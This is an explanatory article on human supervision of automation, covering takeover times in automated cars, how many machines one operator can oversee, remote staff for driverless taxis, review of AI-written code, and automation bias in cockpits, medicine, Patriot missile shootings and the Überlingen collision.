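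Operators can be overloaded during peaks even when their average workload is low. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The pump worker is busy 33 per cent of the time on average, but 100 per cent of the time during the power dip.

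Such peaks are not inevitable if the automation keeps working through a disruption, as it did for Balfe's railway signallers. The risk is greatest when the event that creates the extra work also stops the automation from doing its share.

### Takeover as a time budget

A takeover is the return of control from machine to person during operation. The time budget for it runs from the first sign that the person is needed until the machine reaches its limit, which on the road may mean a collision. Within that time the person has to do five things:

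notice + understand + decide + act + stabilise ≤ time budget

The steps can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still looking around. Adding up their times therefore gives a cautious estimate. But a driver who skips a step has not fully taken over, and time lost on early steps leaves less for later ones.

Most of the evidence comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, the car steered and controlled its speed until a warning or an event on the road required the driver to take over. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

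To find out what lengthens a takeover, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study, so that other features of the experiment stayed constant.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
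| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding something delays a driver's takeover far more than looking at something does. One reason is that the driver has to put it down and move both hands back to the wheel. In one experiment, this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. Age had no clear effect, even between groups in their twenties and groups around seventy.

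The top row of the table matters most for interpreting the average, because it shows that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so, since a driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. In one experiment, people braked 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared, while in another, with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore combines people who hurried with people who had no reason to, so it does not measure how long a person needs to respond.

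The average takeover time may also be too low for a real emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and the second takeover is about a second faster than the first. On the road, an emergency may require a driver's first takeover in months. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. However, nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. People may feel less danger in a simulator and so less need to hurry, which could make the average too high.

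Average takeover times are the wrong statistic for safety, because crashes involve the slowest drivers. The average and the spread of takeover times rise together (correlation 0.82), so a condition that delays the typical driver probably delays the slowest ones by more. But the data cannot describe the one driver in many thousands who has fallen asleep, so Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a generally safe time budget from their results.

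Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues were bolder about how much warning drivers need. One judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. At 120 kilometres an hour a car travels 333 metres in 10 seconds, so its sensors would have to recognise a problem from that distance. That is difficult, and a sudden obstacle or a failed sensor would not give that much warning. Zhang and colleagues still recommend giving priority to earlier warnings, through better sensors and communication between vehicles, over new alarms that might save a fraction of a second.

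### Why a quick response can mislead

The usual definition of takeover time covers only part of the time budget. It ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Many studies count turning the steering wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A startled driver can do either without having looked at the road, and before showing any ability to keep the car in its lane.

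Some of the experiments in the meta-analysis found that drivers under high mental load and with little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. A short takeover time can be a sign of trouble, since people respond fastest when they are closest to a crash. A manufacturer that compared two designs by speed alone might therefore choose the more dangerous one.

Warnings that indicate where the hazard is did not make drivers respond faster on average. But a driver who knows that the danger is on the left may choose a better manoeuvre in the same time, and the usual measure, which records only the first movement, would miss that benefit. To judge whether a driver has regained control, researchers need to follow the car for longer. They can record how close it came to a collision and how hard it braked or swerved, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and also whether it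 stayed in its lane afterwards and whether the driver knew where the other cars were.

The same distinction applies when the person answers a question and never touches the controls. Nylin and colleagues describe a future air traffic system in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The automation's best solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but this would bring it too near the neighbouring controller's airspace, and only the human controller has the authority to ask for permission. The automation can calculate the last moment at which the turn would still work, so the time budget has to include the time the controller needs to understand the proposal and call a colleague. A controller who pressed "accept" within two seconds but didn't make the call would have responded quickly without solving the problem.

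### How many machines can one person supervise?

When one person supervises several machines, the time available for each depends on what the others need. The number of machines one person can supervise effectively is called the fan-out. In the simplest model, it depends only on neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person needs to bring it back to an acceptable state.

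While one machine runs unattended for NT seconds, the operator is free to help others. Each takes IT seconds, so the operator can help NT/IT of them before the original machine needs attention again. Adding that machine gives:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly for 120 seconds between instructions and each instruction takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. The operator spends 20 seconds on each of the seven drones and returns to the first after 140 seconds, when it needs its next instruction. This schedule leaves no time to rest, review the overall situation or correct a mistake. Limiting the operator to 70 per cent of full occupation would reduce the fan-out to 4.9, which in practice means four drones.

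Cummings and Mitchell improved the model by adding wait time (WT), for two kinds of delay. A machine may wait in a queue while the operator is busy with another, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Their version is:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 20 seconds, the example becomes 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait, even though it takes up none of the operator's time, because the drone performs below the acceptable level until someone attends to it. With four drones, each has a 160-second cycle and needs 20 seconds of work, so the operator is busy only half the time. An operator can therefore appear to have time to spare while the drones are already getting too little help. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a given person will manage.

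They tested the idea in a simulator where each participant supervised four armed drones on a mission against air defences. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and the largest source of waiting was loss of awareness, when operators did not realise that a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated version, designed so that operators handled only exceptions, capacity was 36 per cent lower than the simple formula implied. These percentages are rough because only twelve people took part, in four groups of three, according to teaching slides from MIT (2009). The finding about awareness links this problem to the previous one, because automation that reduces queues can still leave delays from inattention.

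Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood described first measuring it by placing simulated robots at random points, giving them random goals and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. The results implied far more capacity than people achieved, because users redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it short, safe tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, makes a similar criticism of the standard models and separates what the robot can do from how the person behaves towards it. A better robot will not raise fan-out much if its operator keeps checking on it, perhaps with good reason.

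Interaction time also changes with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling tend to take longer as robots are added. If the larger group in the example raises interaction time from 20 to 30 seconds, the simple formula gives five drones instead of seven, without counting any waiting time.

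### When the requests arrive together

All these formulas use averages, and the same average can describe a calm shift or an impossible one. If four drones need help at regular intervals, an operator who spends 20 seconds on each may be able to help each one immediately. If all four need help at the same moment, the last waits a minute. That wait only delays a drone that can hover safely, but a drone that is running out of battery may be lost.

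Several machines sometimes need help at once purely by chance. Employers can reduce the effect by letting a team share one queue, because dozens of unrelated machines are unlikely to need help at the same time. A shared queue is much less useful when the requests have a common cause, such as fog, a network failure or a faulty software update, which affects many machines together and keeps the whole team busy. A fleet of identical machines is especially exposed, since a situation that one of them can't handle will probably be a problem for the others too.

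People also understand less when several events happen at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which several drones changed their behaviour and explained why. The students already knew how such drones operate and only had to follow what was happening, but 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

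The designers then changed the display to show a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. Operators have less to read, but their attention now depends on the drone's own estimate of its reliability. In one test scenario, a drone had mistaken a ball for a person. If a drone is confident in such an error, the operator would have less reason to look at it with the new display.

### Remote staff of driverless fleets

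Driverless taxis have made fan-out a commercial question. In *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, Salvador (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency put the world's commercial fleet at about 8,000 vehicles in roughly 20 cities, after the fleet more than doubled during 2025. The cars have no driver inside, but the companies that run them employ people to help the cars remotely.

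Waymo, the largest US operator, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). They supported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. China's regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress (2026).

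By the fan-out formula, one person can look after 43 cars, as Waymo's ratio requires, only if neglect time is at least 42 times interaction time. If a request takes an agent 10 seconds, each car must drive without help for at least seven minutes on average. If it takes 30 seconds, that rises to 21 minutes. According to the Swedish trade report *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* (etn.se), a typical interaction lasts only a few seconds, and in most cases the car solves its problem before the agent answers. These details make the ratio plausible for normal traffic.

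Nobody outside the companies can check how often the cars need remote help, because the companies keep the number of requests secret. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey asked seven US developers of automated vehicles how often their remote staff intervene, and none of them disclosed it. Tesla called the information a trade secret. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the fan-out study, suspects that the companies keep quiet because the frequency of help would reveal how far the cars are from true autonomy. The ratio of 70 remote staff to 3,000 cars rules out continuous remote driving, since nobody can drive 43 cars at once. It does not show how independent the cars are, because it is compatible with a request every ten minutes or every ten hours. Human Progress nevertheless takes the ratio as evidence that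 the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

It also doesn't show how much spare capacity the staff have for a sudden rise in requests. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that Waymo later said a spike in requests to its remote staff had overwhelmed the system. If one car in ten in a fleet of 3,000 asked for help at once, 70 agents would have more than four requests each, and the later ones would have to wait. Stopping to wait for help is usually safer than driving on a guess, but a group of stopped cars can block a junction that emergency vehicles need.

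The remote staff's authority matters as much as their number. Waymo's agents mostly give advice, such as whether a car may pass an emergency vehicle, and the car can reject it, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The company told Markey that it had never used remote driving on US roads, although staff could move a stopped vehicle in rare circumstances. Tesla's staff may drive the car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

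An adviser contributes to sensemaking and decision-making, while the car keeps the execution. If the advice comes late, the car usually just stays stopped for longer. A remote driver also holds execution authority and so faces the whole takeover budget, without the feel of the road and with a network delay. Waymo's connection to its staff in the Philippines has a delay of about 250 milliseconds, according to etn.se. At that delay, a car travels about 1.1 metres at 10 miles an hour, or 3.4 metres at 30 miles an hour, before a command can reach it. A low speed limit is therefore sensible, but it doesn't help a remote driver whose picture of the scene is incomplete. Driving also takes the person's full attention, so their fan-out falls to one until the car drives itself again.

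Ratios of staff to vehicles therefore mean little without a description of what the staff do. The acceptable delay is also unregulated in practice. Axios reports that delays differed across the seven companies, which suggests that each sets its own limit. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that remote assistance needs much stricter standards for a car with nobody inside than for one with a human backup at the wheel. The time budget supports this view, because a backup driver can brake while the remote agent is still working out what is happening.

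### Reviewing what AI agents produce

People who supervise AI agents also have to divide their attention among machines, but their work can usually wait. For example, software engineers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which colleagues normally read before anyone merges them into the main version. If the reviewers are busy, a request can wait in a queue without causing an accident. Reviewers with too much to check take longer or check less carefully.

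*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had met that goal, and it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median length of a pull request had also increased, from 35 changed lines to 61.

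| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company handled the extra volume mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, and because the total number of changes also tripled, the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. Late in the period, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

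He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that those written with AI were about as likely as others to get a human review. The changes written with AI drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. Checking declined across the company's code as a whole, as one would expect if reviewers were short of time rather than especially trusting of AI.

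More capable agents may not relieve this shortage. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its result takes 10 minutes to review, one person can supervise four such agents. A better agent might work for two hours without help but produce a larger change that takes 40 minutes to review, so the fan-out is still four. Fan-out rises only if neglect time grows proportionally faster than review time. Otherwise, a reviewer can take on more agents only by reading less of their work.

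Public code repositories show a similar pattern, in less detail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed changes with traces of AI less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for changes both with and without traces of AI.

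Other counts are more striking but harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of some 33,600 pull requests that agents had written in popular repositories. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of merged pull requests made by a person together with an AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But open-source maintainers often work alone, and the person who used the AI may have checked its output carefully before submitting it. The first paper also warns that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a trace.

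Records like these count reviews but do not measure their quality. An engineer may read a change for an hour and approve it silently, or comment on a variable name and miss a security hole. The available signs of quality at the company He and colleagues studied were reassuring. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. But reversals and quick fixes capture only problems that someone notices soon, so they miss faults that surface a year later and code that works but nobody at the company understands. The share of changes that get merged is even less informative, because lenient reviewers would keep it high.

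A more direct test would be to plant known errors in a random sample of changes and count how many the reviewers catch before merging. Repeating the test at different workloads would show the workload at which a reviewer's approval stops being a check. Managers could then limit the number of changes per reviewer, much as the 70 per cent rule limits how busy a drone operator should be.

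## What happens when the machine advises and the person acts?

A person who has the controls and permission to use them can still carry out a machine's mistake if the machine supplied the understanding or the choice behind the action. For example, a driver may follow a navigation system's directions into a flooded lane, even though they could have looked at the water. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, when other available evidence contradicts it.

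Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it, as when a nurse gives a tenfold overdose that the prescribing software proposed. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alert. Unlike a wrong recommendation, a missing alert gives the nurse nothing specific to check.

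### An adviser that is usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors by comparing people with and without a computer aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching four gauges and reporting when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

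Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. In *Automation*, her report to NASA on the project, Skitka reports that only one student followed none of the wrong instructions and nearly a quarter followed all six.

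The report's averages also show what the aid contributed when it worked:

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction* | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

*Inferred from the other figures.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They handled about 11 more events correctly where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. The 1999 abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed the others, but that is true only of the twelve events the aid got wrong. If the students had behaved the same way whatever the aid's error rate, it would have done more harm than good once it was wrong about more than roughly one event in five.

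That calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If a mistake on one of the twelve faulty events were more than 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary one, the aid would already have been harmful. This is quite possible in a cockpit, because the unusual faults that a warning system handles badly can be among the most dangerous.

The students thought on average that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when it was actually 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, so blind faith does not explain their errors. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they treated it as a colleague covering that part of the job.

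Students earning course credit have little to lose, and those in this experiment had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal. But professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose one.

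Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An operator may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an inquiry that they checked.

### Why a second look may add little

Organisations often respond to such errors by requiring a person to confirm what the machine recommends. The check can help only if the person sees something that would look different if the machine were wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

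odds that the machine is right after the check = odds before × P(what the checker sees | machine right) / P(what the checker sees | machine wrong)

The air-defence crew's screen shows only the symbol "hostile", which looks the same whether the classification is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing the symbol does not change the odds that the classification is right. However alert the crew is, it has no more reason to doubt a wrong label than a right one. It would need better evidence from another source, such as a view through binoculars or a call to another unit.

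People sometimes discount independent evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The shortfalls in the accounts could not show whether the accounts were correct. The number of people accused was better evidence, because so many of them were unlikely to have started stealing at the same time.

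Adding a second checker does not help much if both rely on the same machine. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka's group compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews, and the crews did no better than the individuals. On average, participants missed 31 per cent of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they were not full-time monitors, but most real co-pilots also have other tasks.

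### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Much of the evidence on automation bias now comes from medicine, because doctors have begun to consult language models about diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

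The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so the loss on the three with flawed recommendations would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

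The trial had no group working without AI, which limits what it can show about automation bias. Physicians made worse diagnoses with wrong advice than with right advice, but some of that gap must exist because right advice helped them. Measuring how far wrong advice misled them would require knowing how well physicians did on the same cases without AI.

In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.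 Radiologists working alone would be unlikely to do as badly as 20 per cent, so the wrong suggestions probably drew many of them away from answers they would otherwise have given.

### Doctors who reject right advice

Other experiments have found the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to each classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

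In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them. In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer in 82. The net gain was therefore 57 correct answers out of 5,352. If the dermatologists had adopted the AI's answer every time they disagreed with it, they would have gained 815 correct answers, or about 15 percentage points. The researchers controlled how often the advice was correct, so this figure does not predict what a clinic would gain.

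Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians may have ignored good answers, or may have asked worse questions than the researchers did and so never received those answers.

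Which error is more common seems to depend largely on whether the person already has an answer when the advice arrives. The dermatologists had already settled on an answer, had an average of 15 years of experience and were doing a familiar task, and people in that position tend to reject correct advice. According to research reviewed in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people may also avoid a program after seeing it make mistakes, but even a little control over its output makes them more willing to use it.

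People are more likely to follow wrong advice, an error of commission, when they see the advice before forming their own judgment and lack the experience or means to check it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less on average than the correct ones. The study suggests that people may accept plausible advice because it saves effort or is hard to verify. It also notes that its participants and tasks differed from those of Küper and colleagues.

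Errors of omission become likely when the machine serves as an alarm and the person is busy with something else, as Skitka's students were with the joystick. But those students still followed wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events. At those rates, omissions would outnumber errors of commission only if the aid missed events more than about 1.6 times as often as it gave wrong instructions. Because different conditions make different errors more likely, a hospital would learn very little from a single rate of "over-reliance on AI". A senior specialist and a new trainee using the same program may need opposite corrections.

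### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be the target.

A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They could see the classification and the track's speed and course, and the system had sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself. No reply came, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed, and the battery also lacked some of the codes it needed. An enemy missile would not have replied either, so the silence seemed to confirm the system's mistaken classification. The crew also could not easily consult the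 wider picture of air traffic, because their full communications equipment had not arrived.

Sources differ on whether a person approved the launch. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were then in automatic mode, in which they fire unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the target. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry describes a crew that launched in self-defence, which fits the second account better. The mode affects how much blame the operators deserve, but in either mode they saw the same label on the screen and had the same minute to question it.

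After the Tornado's loss, the Army stopped its Patriots from firing automatically by putting the launchers on standby, which disconnected them from the computer. The software stayed in automatic mode so that it could keep tracking threats. On 2 April, a false track appeared to show an incoming ballistic missile, and a battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Breaking Defense, he meant that the crew should prepare to fire. He did not realise that his order would reconnect the launchers to a computer that was still in automatic mode. The system fired, and the missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

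The operators had some reason to trust the system, which had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Its error rate differs greatly depending on whether one counts sorties or launches. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main combat phase, according to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Two shootings in 41,000 sorties is a rate of 0.005 per cent. But Breaking Defense counts only 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one in five hit an allied aircraft. An operator who had watched the system handle friendly traffic correctly for days had learned little about how far to trust it on the rare occasions when it classified something as a target.

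Kahn and colleagues describe an Army training culture of rote drills and fast engagement, in which operators learned to trust the system without question. The US Navy put more emphasis on human judgement in running its similar Aegis system, but the crew of the USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported that it was descending. A policy of trusting people more than the machine reduces errors caused by following a faulty system, but it still allows errors caused by human misjudgement.

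### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany because their crews followed advice from different sources. All 71 people on board died. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

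Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It first warns a crew about nearby traffic and gives an instruction only if the danger grows. The two systems communicate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

One controller was working alone that night, covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that Skyguide's management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the collision warning on his screen and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen, and noticed the conflict late.

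The German accident investigators' 2004 report gives this sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
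| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports to the controller that it is following a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The controller had no display of TCAS instructions, so he did not know that he was contradicting one. Once the Tupolev was descending, he believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. He had also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, which may have made them suspect a third aircraft that TCAS could not detect.

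The crew followed a person when the machine was right, so this was not automation bias. They had a reasonable case for doing so. A controller normally sees all the traffic, while TCAS detects only aircraft with working transponders. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Other guidance prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. The investigators blamed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules, as well as the controller's late instruction and the staffing in Zurich.

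When one crew obeys TCAS and the other disobeys it, the result can also be more dangerous than no response at all. The Boeing's crew followed an instruction to descend that was meant to be paired with a climb by the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed below it. Pilots therefore need a common rule even if TCAS is sometimes wrong, because each crew's safety depends on knowing what the other will do.

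### The warning from Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller near Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747, flight 907, to descend when he meant to instruct a DC-10, flight 958. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller's instruction while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended towards each other. The trainee's supervisor tried to correct the mistake but addressed a flight number that did not exist.

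The two aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, missed each other by roughly 135 metres after the 747's captain, who could see the DC-10 in daylight, pushed his aircraft into a steeper dive. About 100 people on the 747 were injured. The crews at Überlingen made the same combination of choices, but at night, when it was much harder to judge the other aircraft's path by eye.

In July 2002, days after the collision in Germany, Japanese investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, give TCAS instructions clear priority. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports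 that the conflict is over.

The rule deliberately gives up some human checking. A crew will usually follow a false TCAS instruction, and an experienced captain might sometimes have chosen better. But crews have only seconds, TCAS updates its measurements faster than a controller's radar, and a captain who improvises cannot coordinate with the other aircraft. Engineers later also changed the software so that TCAS can more readily reverse its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

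The two countries prosecuted different people. A Tokyo court acquitted the trainee and his supervisor in 2006, but the High Court convicted them of professional negligence in 2008. It sentenced the trainee to one year in prison and the supervisor to eighteen months, both suspended, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010.

The controller at Überlingen never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in February 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended one-year prison sentences and the fourth a fine. Unlike the Japanese courts, which punished the people who had given and supervised the mistaken instruction, the Swiss court held managers responsible for the conditions in which a controller worked alone. In a 2006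 civil case, a court in Konstanz held the German state liable to Bashkirian Airlines because Germany had left control of its airspace to a Swiss company without a valid legal basis.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Telling people to be careful has limited effect. In Skitka's experiment with crews, displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced neither errors of omission nor errors of commission. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* that training that explained automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. A trained person can make a habit of checking each recommendation, but when the machine misses an event, there is no recommendation to check.

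Evidence that making people accountable improves their performance is limited. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Explanations should help if they give the person something to test. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work on 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

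| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, with reasons* | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

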